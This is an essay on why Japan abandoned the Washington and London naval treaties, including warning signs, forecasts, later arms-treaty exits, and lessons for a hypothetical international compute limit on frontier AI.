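| Explanation | Was the decision fixed before March 1934? | What would have kept Japan in? | What did the navy want? | What would treaty supporters have done if still in office? |
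|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion in China | Yes, soon after the conquest of Manchuria | A fleet strong enough to deter American interference | A free hand in East Asia | Left, to protect Manchuria |
| War plans | Yes, within the navy | At least 70 percent, with freedom to build larger ships | An end to limits on ship size | Left, because they faced the same American fleet |
| American rearmament | No | A halt to American building | A low limit on everyone | Renewed, if the Americans slowed down |
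| Wounded status | Not necessarily | Equality in name | Parity, at any level of tonnage | Refused a ratio but accepted other limits |
| Defeat of the moderates | No, it was open until the removals of 1933 | Terms that moderate officers could defend | Each faction wanted something different | Renewed |
| Rigid diplomacy | No, it was open until the talks of 1934 | A better ratio | Parity as an opening bid | Renewed on better terms |

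### Was the decision fixed before the American act of March 1934?

The navy had turned against the London treaty almost as soon as Japan signed it. On 23 July 1930 the Supreme Military Council, a body of senior officers, told the emperor in an official reply that the navy opposed continuing the treaty after 1936. Hirohito had expected this, and according to Asada he tried to get an assurance that the navy's policy would not bind Japan at the conference due in 1935. Suetsugu wrote to Kato that the only course left was "to force our way to the abrogation of the fatal treaty".

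The United States was building very few warships in 1930, so Roosevelt's programme cannot have caused this hostility. But the treaty was going to expire anyway, and the council's reply ruled out only the same terms after 1936. A navy that still hoped for 70 percent in heavy cruisers could have fully agreed with that reply, and Japan was still proposing ratios in December 1932.

In the autumn of 1933, Yokoyama Ichiro, an assistant naval attaché in Washington, visited Commander Zacharias at the US Naval War College while on leave and hinted that Japan might send Nomura as a special envoy to improve relations. Zacharias liked the idea because he thought it might restrain the demand for parity. Takamitsu takes the approach as a sign that the balance between the factions was still delicate, but it was informal, and nobody knows how many officers in Tokyo were behind it.

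By the end of that year a senior admiral had told the American attaché that Japan would demand parity. The Vinson-Trammell Act came after the navy's demand but before the government's decision. The policy went to the emperor on 7 September 1934, and Miura, following Kotani, dates the government's decision to leave the Washington treaty to 3 December. The act alone therefore can't explain the navy's demand, though it may explain why some ministers gave way to the navy. An explanation that starts with the American announcement of March 1933 fits the dates much better.

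Two kinds of document would settle the question. A naval staff plan from 1931 or 1932 that already called for parity in 1935 would rule out American building as the cause of the demand. A full record of the ministers' discussions in the summer of 1934 would show whether anyone used the new act to persuade Okada. Without such a record, the order of events shows only that the act could have had some influence.

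### Would 70 percent have kept Japan in?

Japan's admirals had long asked for 70 percent, but some of them never thought it was enough. At Washington in 1921, Kato Kanji argued that Japan had a right to parity and that accepting 70 percent was already its greatest concession. In 1923 a navy committee preparing for the next conference suggested that Japan first propose parity and then settle for 80 percent, but officers committed to 70 percent overruled it.

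That episode supports the sixth explanation, because it shows Japanese planners treating parity as an opening bid. Other leaders were flexible even about 70 percent. Admiral Saito Makoto, who led the delegation to Geneva in 1927, regarded it as "a mere criterion for negotiations". He was prime minister from May 1932 until July 1934, most of the period when the demand for parity hardened.

The settlement of 1930 only partly tests whether the navy would have accepted 70 percent in every class. Japan received 69.75 percent in auxiliaries as a whole, and the navy called the result defective. But Kato objected mainly to the limits on heavy cruisers and submarines, because his plans required both types of ship. He said the shortage of submarines would hinder the capture of the Philippines and patrols as far as Hawaiian waters. An overall 70 percent was the least important of the navy's three demands,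 so its anger at the settlement does not prove that it would have refused 70 percent in every class.

Such an offer in 1932 or 1933 might well have produced another treaty for a few years, but by September 1934 it was probably too late. The 1923 committee had planned to retreat from parity to a lower figure, but the 1934 policy ruled out any ratio, and when Britain suggested its "sloping line", Yamamoto and Matsudaira had no authority to accept it.

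The United States was not going to make the offer. Takamitsu goes further than Hall. She argues that after the Amau statement of April 1934, the State Department's Far Eastern division decided that the United States needed freedom to build, and that the best way to get it was for Japan to end the treaty. In her account, the United States refused any change except equal percentage cuts in order to bring this about, not simply because it preferred no treaty to a weaker one. Davis's willingness to explore a British compromise suggests that not every American official shared this aim.

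The best evidence of how far Japan would have compromised would be Yamamoto's complete instructions, including any fallback terms Tokyo had authorised. A naval staff comment on a hypothetical offer of 70 or 80 percent would be almost as good. Japan's stated positions in London cannot settle the question, because negotiators rarely reveal how much they would concede.

### Would equality in name have been enough?

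In November 1934 Britain offered Japan something close to recognition as an equal without an equal fleet, and Japan refused. The refusal seriously weakens the view that the navy mainly wanted recognition, but the test was imperfect because the offer would have bound Japan by contract to a smaller fleet.

Kato's letters show how hard it is to isolate prestige as a motive. On 5 February 1930 he told Admiral Abo, the senior naval adviser in London, that the issue was "no longer our naval power per se but our national prestige and credibility". Around the same time he wrote that the Americans wanted to hold Japan to a low ratio so that they could dominate China. He also asked Abo for more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression, which he thought would rouse the public and force the government to take a harder line. He seems to have resented the low ratio as an insult while also fearing its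 strategic effect and using it for propaganda.

In the autumn of 1934, the American naval attaché thought that Japan might postpone its demand for parity for several years, but not abandon it, if the United States withdrew from the Philippines or changed its immigration law. Congress had already promised the Philippines independence. Changing the immigration law would not have weakened the American navy and, if the attaché was right, could have delayed Japan's demand. However, he was reporting an impression, and the Japanese army had been willing the year before to make concessions on immigration in exchange for Manchuria.

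A symbolic offer without a contract would have been a fairer test. Private naval correspondence about the British plan from the week after Matsudaira received it could show whether officers objected to the hidden ratio, the binding promise or limitation itself.

### Did the navy want parity or an end to limits?

Historians disagree about the purpose of the common upper limit. Kotani thinks Japan meant it to abolish the ratio and allow a Japanese fleet equal to the American one. Takamitsu thinks Japan was trying to hold the British and American fleets down to a size that it could afford. Either could be true, depending on how high the limit was, but Japan left Britain and the United States to propose the figure, so the diplomatic record cannot show which aim Japan preferred.

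Kato Kanji's view of economic power suggests that even parity would not have satisfied him for long. He wrote that arms limitation could never be thorough unless it also limited national strength. He also rejected the British and American claim that their wider responsibilities required larger fleets, arguing that modern fleets could move and concentrate quickly. If the United States could outbuild Japan after a war began, fleets that started equal would not stay equal. This reasoning supports keeping American peacetime strength as low as possible, but also distrusting any treaty that did not limit American shipbuilding capacity.

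Japan's formal policy in September 1934 was to seek parity under a treaty. The next month, the naval staff requested a battleship that the existing treaties did not allow. The simplest reading is that the navy would have accepted a low common limit in 1934, did not expect to get one, and lost interest in any limit as work on the new battleship advanced. Officers who had always wanted to be rid of the treaties could support the demand for parity alongside those who would have been content with equality.

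A staff paper specifying an acceptable tonnage would help to decide between these groups' views. Evidence of what the navy planned to do with the giant battleships if the other powers accepted Yamamoto's proposal to abolish battleships would be even more useful. An agreement to cancel them would mean he was negotiating in earnest, while orders for the designers to continue regardless would mean the proposal was for show.

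### Would the purged officers have renewed the treaties?

The men Osumi removed had defended the 1930 treaty without much enthusiasm for its terms. Asada stresses that Yamanashi and Hori were not entirely satisfied with the compromise Reed and Matsudaira had negotiated, but thought it their duty to consider money and diplomacy as well. Sakonji telegraphed from London that accepting it was "simply out of the question", though he may have been passing on Abo's opinion. He thought Japan had been given a token 70 percent overall while losing what mattered in heavy cruisers and submarines.

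Asada presents evidence that Yamamoto, whom popular memory has often placed in the treaty faction, furiously opposed the compromise as a naval adviser in London in 1930. When a Finance Ministry official raised the cost, Yamamoto threatened to hit him. After Tokyo accepted the terms, he asked Takarabe to resign in protest. Yamamoto was Hori's friend and hated the purge, but he evidently did not share all of Hori's views on the treaty.

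The purge did make a difference. Yamanashi and Hori disliked parts of the 1930 settlement, but they helped carry it through. They accepted that a prime minister could overrule the naval staff, and Hamaguchi was willing to do so. He told Yamanashi on 25 March that he would not risk breaking up the conference even if he lost his office or his life. Two days later the emperor strengthened his resolve by urging him to conclude the treaty quickly for the sake of world peace.

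The comparison with 1934 suggests that restoring a few admirals to office would not have been enough. They would also have needed a prime minister ready to fight the staff. Okada had helped to save the treaty in 1930, but he did not fight the staff four years later. With such a prime minister, the admirals would probably have sought a higher ratio or a short extension, since they had no obvious reason to renew the 60 percent limit on battleships unchanged. They would have been more likely than Nagano's superiors to accept the treaty of March 1936, which set no ratio and under which Japan would have learned what other navies were building.

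A letter or memorandum about the coming conference, written by Hori, Yamanashi or Sakonji in 1933 or 1934, could confirm what is now a guess, but only if it stated the terms its author would accept. General regret about the navy's direction, such as Yamamoto expressed to Hori, is not enough.

### Timing, form and refusal

Several of the explanations are compatible because they explain different things. The terms of the two treaties largely explain the timing, since they made the end of 1936 the natural moment to leave and December 1934 the first useful date for giving notice. American naval building and the removals of 1933 help to explain why the navy's position hardened as December 1934 approached. The conquest of Manchuria contributed less directly, by weakening the assumption that Japan would not fight the United States and by making American goodwill less valuable to the civilians who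 had twice overruled the navy to keep it.

Kato Kanji's belief in an equal right to arms explains better than fear of American ships why Japan asked for a common limit and rejected every ratio, including favourable ones. That fear could have led Japan to ask instead for 70 percent, for 80, or for a halt to construction. The demand for a common limit also appealed to a public that resented the existing ratio and to planners who wanted to choose their own mix of ships, which may be why officers with quite different aims could unite behind it.

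Neither the date nor the slogan required Japan to refuse every compromise. For 1934, the most persuasive reason on the Japanese side is the changes inside the navy, which left few senior officers willing to defend a bargain the staff disliked. American policy made refusal easier by never making Japan choose between parity and a substantially better ratio. For 1936, the battleship plan matters more, because the ratio was about to expire but the treaty on offer would still have limited the size of Japan's new ships and required Japan to announce their details in advance.

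## Which warning signs would have predicted the breakdown

The diaries and letters that historians now use stayed private until long after the war. An observer in 1934 had to judge Japan's intentions from treaty texts, published building figures, naval appointments, ministers' speeches and embassy gossip. These sources were enough to foresee the notice of December 1934, but they gave little idea of what Japan would do afterwards.

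### Seven signs and their dates

The table lists seven possible signs in the order an attentive outsider could have seen them. Lead times are the number of calendar months from each sign to December 1934.

| Sign | First visible | Lead time in months | Explanation that makes it matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed expiry date | April 1930, in the text of the London treaty | 56 | None in particular; it affects the timing |
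| Violence against the agreement's defenders | November 1930, when a gunman shot Hamaguchi | 49 | Defeat of the moderates |
| Removal of officials who made the agreement | March 1933, when Yamanashi left the navy | 21 | Defeat of the moderates |
| Exit from a related institution | March 1933, when Japan announced it would leave the League | 21 | Expansion in China, wounded status |
| Transfer of authority to the agreement's opponents | October 1933, when new rules strengthened the naval staff | 14 | Defeat of the moderates |
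| A demand for a better number turns into rejection of the formula | January 1934, in speeches by Osumi and Hirota | 11 | Wounded status |
| One party reaches its ceiling while its rival has room to grow | February 1934, in published tonnage figures | 10 | American rearmament |

All seven warning signs were visible by February 1934, three months before Britain invited Japan to preliminary talks. The tonnage figures were the easiest to see. Hall takes them from the February 1934 issue of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, which any subscriber could have read.

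Outsiders would have found the changes inside the Japanese navy harder to follow. An admiral's move from a ministry bureau to a squadron might have been routine sea duty, and only after several such moves in the autumn of 1933 did they suggest a purge. The new staff rules were internal, so outsiders could have noticed that sign in October 1933 at the earliest. But Hall's sources on Japanese naval politics that year include a memorandum of 25 October by the British naval attaché in Tokyo, so at least one foreign government was paying attention.

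The earliest signs were the least informative. An observer could tell from the expiry date when Japan might leave, but not whether it would. The attack on Hamaguchi showed that defending naval limitation was dangerous, but Japan was still proposing ratios at Geneva two years later.

The change in Japan's demand gave less warning but was much more specific. A government that wants 70 percent instead of 60 may settle for 65, but one that rejects every ratio leaves negotiators no figure to compromise on. The Taranaki Daily News reported that Osumi told parliament on 27 January 1934 that Japan intended to serve notice within a year, demanding a change in the ratios. The notice came eleven months later. But a minister might make such a threat to get a better ratio. Four days after Osumi spoke, Hirota questioned whether ratios were rational but also said that Japan had not yet decided its policy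 for the conference, Grew reported.

A sign can predict an event without causing it. Japan's exit from the League showed that its government was willing to give up a major agreement, so observers had reason to think the notice more likely, even if the two decisions had no direct connection. The table also omits causes that left no public sign, including what may have been the strongest reason for the walkout of 1936, the giant battleship that the navy kept secret.

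### Forecasts of the notice

Foreign governments at first saw Japan's notice only as a possibility. In late January 1934 MacDonald, the British prime minister, told an American diplomat that Japan would claim to be free to build if Britain and the United States refused to revise the ratio, and asked, "What then?", according to a telegram in the U.S. State Department's files. That spring, according to Hall, British ministers assumed, in preparing for the talks, that Japan would reject the ratio system and the United States would defend it. On 14 June the American embassy in Tokyo reported that Japan's Foreign Ministry and navy disagreed about abrogating the Washington treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's index.

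In July the diplomatic correspondent of London's *Daily Herald* predicted that Japan would denounce both treaties unless it got complete parity, according to a cabled summary in Papers Past. He thought this destroyed all hope of a successful conference in 1935. On 29 August a Japanese Foreign Ministry spokesman said openly that Japan would have to abrogate the treaty if the other powers rejected its scheme, according to another press report in Papers Past.

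Captain Rogers's report of 7 September was accurate more because of his sources than his foresight, since Japan had already settled its policy. Five days later, *Japan's Naval Policy* (1934), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, reached a similar conclusion using only cables and Japanese journals. It predicted that Japan would demand parity and, if refused, act independently, as it had at Geneva over China. It also noted systematic efforts to rouse the Japanese public in favour of parity, but did not mention the retired admirals or the unbuilt American tonnage.

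By 20 October, the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Problems* (1934) had described Japan's denunciation of the treaty as "the general expectation". The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) said the denunciation had been "so long and so authoritatively predicted" that it hardly changed the international situation. *The Times*, quoted in a British dispatch headed *Naval Treaty*, called it "universally foreseen".

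That was an exaggeration, because some well-placed people had given reassuring advice. In early June Simon told Davis that, according to Matsudaira, Japan had made no official claim to a higher ratio. In July Okada, who had helped save the 1930 treaty, became prime minister. In September Yoshida Shigeru, a former vice foreign minister, brought Grew a private message from Hirota that Japan's position might be less rigid than the press suggested. Yoshida added that the elder statesman Saionji had chosen Okada because he wanted the naval conference to succeed.

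Grew sent his telegram about this visit within about a week of the policy reaching the emperor. Yoshida may have been sincere, and he warned Grew not to be too optimistic. But his message shows why a friendly prime minister was an unreliable sign. Whether Okada could overrule the navy mattered more than his opinions, and the changes of 1933 suggested that he could not.

### Grew's forecast of what would follow

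On 27 December 1934, two days before Japan gave notice, Grew sent Washington a forecast that he admitted was "guesswork". He wrote that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments", would make new proposals within the next two years, and would seek a compromise once the United States had built up to the treaty limits. The embassy's counselor and its naval and military attachés each read the despatch and agreed with it.

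Grew believed that Japan had based its policy on the assumption that the United States would never build all the ships the treaties allowed. American construction would prove that assumption wrong, and Japan could not afford to respond. Its budget for 1935–36 was about 2.19 billion yen, of which the army and navy took 47 percent. Its national debt would reach an estimated 9.88 billion yen in 1936, almost as much as the national income of 10.6 billion. The comparison was rough because the income figure was for 1930, a depression year. Grew recognised that Japan's leaders had taught the public to demand parity, but he thought they were skilled enough at propaganda to change the public's mind.

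Much of the same despatch counts against this forecast. Grew described armed forces that could override the government and commit "national 'hara-kiri'", and a liberal opinion too weak to restrain them. If he was right about that, the forecast also depended on someone in Tokyo being able to make the navy accept that a race would be ruinous. He was also thinking of a race in numbers of ships, and could not have known about the navy's plan for giant battleships.

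The compromise Grew expected never came. His defenders could say that Japan never tried to match the American fleet ship for ship, and that the United States did not reach its treaty limits in destroyers and submarines until fiscal year 1938. But by then Japan had begun work on Yamato and was refusing even to exchange information about its naval construction.

Others shared Grew's expectation that cost or pressure would restrain Japan. The Spectator said that Japan's budget deficit and the prospect of American air bases in the Pacific might influence Tokyo before the treaty expired. Waikato Times' *Japan and Naval Power* (1934) said that only firm resistance by Britain and the United States might make Japan hesitate or compromise. According to the Northern Advocate's *Full Security* (1934), Ambassador Saito told the American press that he was "not at all anxious" about a naval race because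 the governments concerned were rational. Saito was defending his government's decision, so his opinion is worth little as a forecast, but he made the same assumption as Grew.

Other predictions were more accurate. Wakatsuki had warned in October 1933 that a failed conference would bring a race with the United States. In December 1934 Time's *Words of Warning* said that only a miracle could stop Japan from scrapping the ratio and starting a naval race, but gave few reasons for expecting the race. The Dominion predicted that Japan would build up to parity, "if not beyond it". Japan did build toward parity, but it had only about 70 percent of American strength in 1941.

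### Why the exit was easier to predict than the sequel

To predict the notice, an observer had to judge whether one government would use an existing right by a known date. Japanese officials also had a reason to advertise their intention, because they wanted public support. In December 1934 Amau, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, said that no Japanese government that compromised on ending the treaty "could last one day". After such statements, keeping the treaty would have embarrassed the cabinet more than leaving it.

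What came next depended on decisions that nobody had yet made, including votes in Congress, Japanese budgets and Britain's response to Germany. The signs in the table could not have predicted it either, because Japan would have ended the old treaty whether it wanted a better one or none at all.

Even the negotiators had reason to expect a compromise. *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks*, a photograph caption in the World War II Multimedia Database written or adapted by Jason McDonald, describes a tentative building schedule for 1937 to 1942 that Chatfield and Yamamoto revealed to Standley as the London talks closed. Britain would build six capital ships and Japan two, and Japan would build no aircraft carriers or heavy cruisers. In return, Japan could build 60,000 tons of submarines to Britain's 17,500. Yamamoto and Matsudaira refused to take responsibility for the Japanese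 figures, but an American who saw them could reasonably have thought a deal was possible.

The uncertainty lasted almost until the treaties expired. On 18 December 1936 Grew reported that the British ambassador in Tokyo expected Japan to try for some kind of naval agreement the following year. The ambassador expected this even though he had information that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns, which was one of the best clues to Japan's plans that any foreigner obtained. Grew drew the better conclusion that, if the report was true, the navy was probably not ready for an agreement.

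The walkout of January 1936 was partly predictable. In June 1935 Admiral Kobayashi, who had defended the 1930 treaty, told the American naval attaché that he saw no chance of a new treaty that year and that it would be better to wait a year or two before trying seriously. Four days after the conference opened, the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Is It a Deadlock?* (1935) reported that nobody could see how to avoid a deadlock. But a deadlock over total tonnage did not oblige Japan to leave.

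News about individual officers, such as Kato Kanji's retirement in November 1935, would have misled an observer at this stage. In June, according to Grew, the American naval attaché counted Nagano among the "more conservative and more broad-minded" senior officers who hoped to soften the navy's demands. Less than seven months later, he led the delegation out of the conference. The attaché may still have judged him correctly, because Nagano's instructions allowed no concession.

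### False alarms in 1927 and 1930

A warning sign is useful only if it seldom appears when an agreement is going to survive. The 1927 Geneva conference on auxiliaries collapsed, yet the powers that had met at Geneva signed the London treaty three years later. The main quarrel at Geneva was between Britain and the United States, and Hall says their relations reached their lowest point afterwards. A failed conference is therefore weak evidence that any particular member is about to leave.

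Japan ratified the London Naval Treaty in October 1930 despite the quarrel that year over the right of supreme command. Anyone judging by the volume of protest would have wrongly expected Japan to reject the treaty.

Most of the signs in the table were absent at that point. Most of the officials who had made the agreement were still influential, a supporter of the treaty had replaced Kato as chief of staff, and Japan had been bargaining over a number. An observer who looked at who held authority and at the form of Japan's demand would have judged both 1930 and 1934 correctly. An expiry date is a less reliable sign, since the original pause in building capital ships was due to end in 1931 and the powers extended it.

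It is easy to draw up a list of warning signs that matches Japan's case today, because anyone who does so knows what happened in 1934 and will naturally choose signs that fit. Fair evidence that the signs predict a breakdown would have to come from other treaties.

### The ends of three later treaties

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The American demand had changed much as Japan's had. President Clinton's administration had tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited missile defence, but George W. Bush's administration, which took office in January 2001, wanted to be free of it. The change of administration also put the treaty's critics in charge of policy. But the treaty had no expiry date, and nobody had used violence against its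 supporters.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. The treaty did not bind China, so the United States faced a rival that was free to build more of these missiles. But a checklist of warning signs based only on Japan would have missed the most important one. Since 2014, the United States had publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

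New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a fixed term and allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and later that year withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*).

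The consequences of these exits were also harder to predict than the exits themselves. In May 2002, before the American withdrawal from the ABM treaty took effect, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to reduce the number of deployed nuclear warheads, although critics had warned that the end of the treaty would start an arms race. By contrast, within three weeks of the INF treaty's end, the United States tested a type of missile that the treaty had banned.

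### A worked example with invented numbers

All three of these treaties ended, so they cannot show how often the same signs appear before treaties that survive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, requires that frequency. It multiplies the odds of a breakdown by a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the sign if a breakdown is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if one is not.

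The numbers here are purely hypothetical. Suppose an observer begins by giving a treaty a 20 percent chance of breaking down within two years. Suppose also that ministers publicly reject the treaty's formula before 60 percent of breakdowns, but in only 10 percent of similar periods when the treaty survives. Then:

- The starting odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.10 = 6.
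- The new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60 percent.

The observer then learns that the government has removed the officials who made the treaty. If this happens before 50 percent of breakdowns and in 20 percent of periods when treaties survive, its likelihood ratio is 2.5. The odds of a breakdown rise to 3.75 to 1, a probability of 79 percent.

That second step is valid only if the two signs are independent both among treaties that break down and among those that survive. In Japan they probably were not, because some of the officers who wanted to remove the treaty's supporters also wanted parity. Once an observer knew about the demand for parity, the removals were weaker evidence of a breakdown. If their likelihood ratio was only 1.2, the probability would rise from 60 percent to 64. Anyone who multiplied the likelihood ratios of all seven signs as if they were independent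 would have become far too confident.

The false alarm rate matters even more. If ministers rejected the formula in 40 percent of the periods when treaties survived, instead of 10 percent, the sign's likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, and seeing it would raise the probability of a breakdown from 20 percent to just 27 percent.

Japan's case is not enough to estimate these percentages. It shows that the signs can come before a breakdown, but one breakdown cannot show whether a sign precedes 90 percent of breakdowns or 30 percent. It also provides almost no evidence about false alarms beyond the few years in which this treaty system survived.

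To estimate the likelihoods, researchers would need to record the signs in the same way for many treaties, including ones that lasted. Wan and colleagues' database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 might be a place to start, but they sorted the agreements by type of oversight. Researchers would still have to work out, year by year, who had lost office in each member state and what its ministers were demanding.

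## What carries over to agreements limiting AI

The United States and China have no binding agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported that they would also share testing methods. The talks involve no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

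*Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) reports that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, though he said its "bad elements" needed careful management. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Such a rule would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how capable the systems become.

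Others want a wider agreement. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November, The Next Web reported that month.

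### Quotas and a common ceiling

Applying the warning signs from the 1930s to AI requires an example treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers one in which the NATO countries and China limit training compute, so that no developer can use more than a set amount of calculation to train an AI model.

This limit is more like the 35,000-ton limit on battleships than the 5:5:3 ratio, because it is the same for every country and ranks none below another. But it does not restrict how many models a country trains or how many chips it owns. To limit those too, governments would have to set national totals and decide whether the totals should be equal.

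Suppose that country A uses 100 units of training compute a year and country B uses 40. These numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | A's limit | B's limit | What A must give up | What B may add | B as share of A, if both use their full limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas of 5:3 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 60% |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 100% |
| Common ceiling of 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 100% |
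| Common ceiling of 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% |

The quotas would preserve A's lead by treaty, which B might resent, but only B would have room to grow. A's government would watch B expand by half while its own total stayed the same, much as Japan watched American shipbuilding after 1933. A common ceiling would remove the formal inequality, but wherever it was set, A would lose its lead if B could use its full allowance.

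Under a common ceiling, China could have equality on paper but be unable to reach the limit because of American export controls. Bessent said that the best AI chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from the second tier of the American company Nvidia's range. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China would therefore have good reason to ask for chips in return for signing. If it later made enough advanced chips of its own, which Bessent thinks is probably many years away, it could expand quickly without breaking any rule, and American officials might see that as a threat.

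### Better algorithms and better ships

A fixed limit on compute would not stop AI from improving. Finke points out that better algorithms and training data would continue to raise performance. One simple way to represent this is to multiply physical compute by efficiency, the useful training that a developer gets from each unit. With invented rates of progress:

- B, with 60 units, matches A, with 100, once B's methods are 1.67 times as efficient as A's.
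- If A's efficiency rises by 60 percent a year and B's doubles, B gains 25 percent a year on A and catches up in about 2.3 years.
- If everyone's efficiency doubles each year, an unchanged limit allows 32 times as much effective compute after five years. To hold effective compute steady, governments would have to halve the limit every year.

Japan's navy similarly responded to the tonnage limits by putting more weapons on each ship, until some proved unsafe at sea. But its designers had to build each improvement into a particular hull, whereas a better algorithm can work on all of a developer's suitable chips at once, and rivals may copy it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key AI ideas would leak even under the security of Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb.

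Japan could not lawfully build Yamato while it remained in the treaties, but a country could develop more efficient algorithms without exceeding a compute limit. A country that was good at finding them would therefore have less reason to leave. The agreement might last longer than the naval treaties did, but restrain its members less each year as algorithms improved. Finke envisages gradually raising the limit as AI becomes safer, but governments might first have to agree to lower it to offset these improvements.

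### Who would defend the limit

If a compute treaty existed, a transfer of authority from the officials who had negotiated it to a department responsible for keeping the American lead would be a serious warning. Japan saw a similar shift in 1933, when the Navy Ministry lost its leading moderates and much of its authority. More than one American department is already involved in AI policy towards China. Bessent, at the Treasury, has publicly supported the talks, while the Commerce Department restricts chips. He has voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over those restrictions, though he now plays down the disagreement. Outsiders would probably find a similar transfer of authority in Beijing harder to see.

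Companies would matter more than they did in the 1930s. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Companies' support for limits might not last, because a developer already at the limit might welcome a rule that held back its competitors, then oppose it once they had caught up. On the other hand, no minister can remove companies that support limits in the way Osumi retired admirals who supported the naval treaties.

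If a government claimed that every country had an equal right to computing power, or that no treaty could restrict its computing, it would be rejecting the formula, not just bargaining over its quota. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen come close to the second claim, even though no treaty limiting AI exists yet.

This sign would probably give more false alarms than it did in 1934, because a government could honestly conclude that better algorithms had made a compute limit useless. Finke suggests that governments might instead limit abilities such as self-copying or carrying out cyberattacks without human help, though he admits that these are hard to define. Other members could ask whether the government proposing a new formula was also offering a definite limit on itself. Japan proposed a common upper limit but never named a tonnage for it.

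### Finke's exit terms

Finke distinguishes between conditions for relaxing an agreement and conditions for ending it. He surveys the exit terms of earlier arms and environmental agreements and finds none that specified what had to be achieved before the whole treaty could end. The terms mainly dealt with a member that wanted to leave early.

He judges possible conditions, in order of importance, by how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they preserve, how easily members can verify them and whether they have a successful precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous.

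Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

He bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, although the fastest planned one of about a gigawatt will take twelve. Members should be free to respond by the time the outsider is ready.

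| | Washington treaty | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date a member could be free | 31 December 1936, nearly 15 years after signing | Four months after notice |
| Length of notice | Two years | Four months |
| Reason required | None | Extraordinary events |
| Effect of one member's notice | Ended the treaty for everyone | Releases that member |

Finke writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than thirteen years old at that point and ended five weeks before its fifteenth anniversary. He also cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to have no withdrawal clause if no outside country could compete. But the treaty had a withdrawal clause, so it is a better precedent for a long period without withdrawal than for a treaty that never allows it.

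If Japan's notice had taken effect after four months, the Washington treaty would have ended on 29 April 1935, more than seven months before the London conference opened. Four months is very little time to negotiate a replacement. The actual notice period was longer, but it did not save the naval treaties, and Japan used part of it to choose a design for its giant battleship.

A country could prepare to leave a compute treaty before giving any notice. A limit on the size of each training run would not stop it from building data centres or buying chips, so it could start a much larger run on the day the treaty stopped binding it. To get useful warning, the other members would need to monitor large data centres as well as training runs.

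Finke acknowledges that, under the five-year term, developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing, and its opponents would know exactly when to press their case. Japan's navy likewise knew six years in advance that the London treaty would expire.

Finke assumes that members could not shut down one another's data centres and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. According to Miura, this motive had weakened in Japan by 1935.

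### The case against the comparison

Probably the best objection to the comparison is that warships were large, slow to build and hard to hide, while AI is digital and much harder to detect. But Japan hid the size of Yamato and its guns for years. Data centres may be easy enough to count, but it is harder to tell what runs inside them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer example, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. It took defectors to expose a secret Soviet weapons programme. The United States rejected one proposed verification method partly to protect companies' confidential information, and AI developers would surely raise the same concern.

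Governments owned the fleets they limited in 1922. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that signed an AI treaty would also have to bind those companies by law. Governments saved money by not building ships under the naval treaties, whereas limits on AI could slow economic growth, because AI has far more civilian uses than a battleship. Governments might therefore be more tempted to leave an AI treaty.

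AI also changes faster than warships did. The British, American and Japanese navies could plan around the same types of ship for a decade, but a compute limit might be out of date within a year or two. Warning signs like those that appeared ten or eleven months before Japan gave notice would still be useful under a treaty with four months' notice, but the balance between the members might have changed by the time anyone acted on them.

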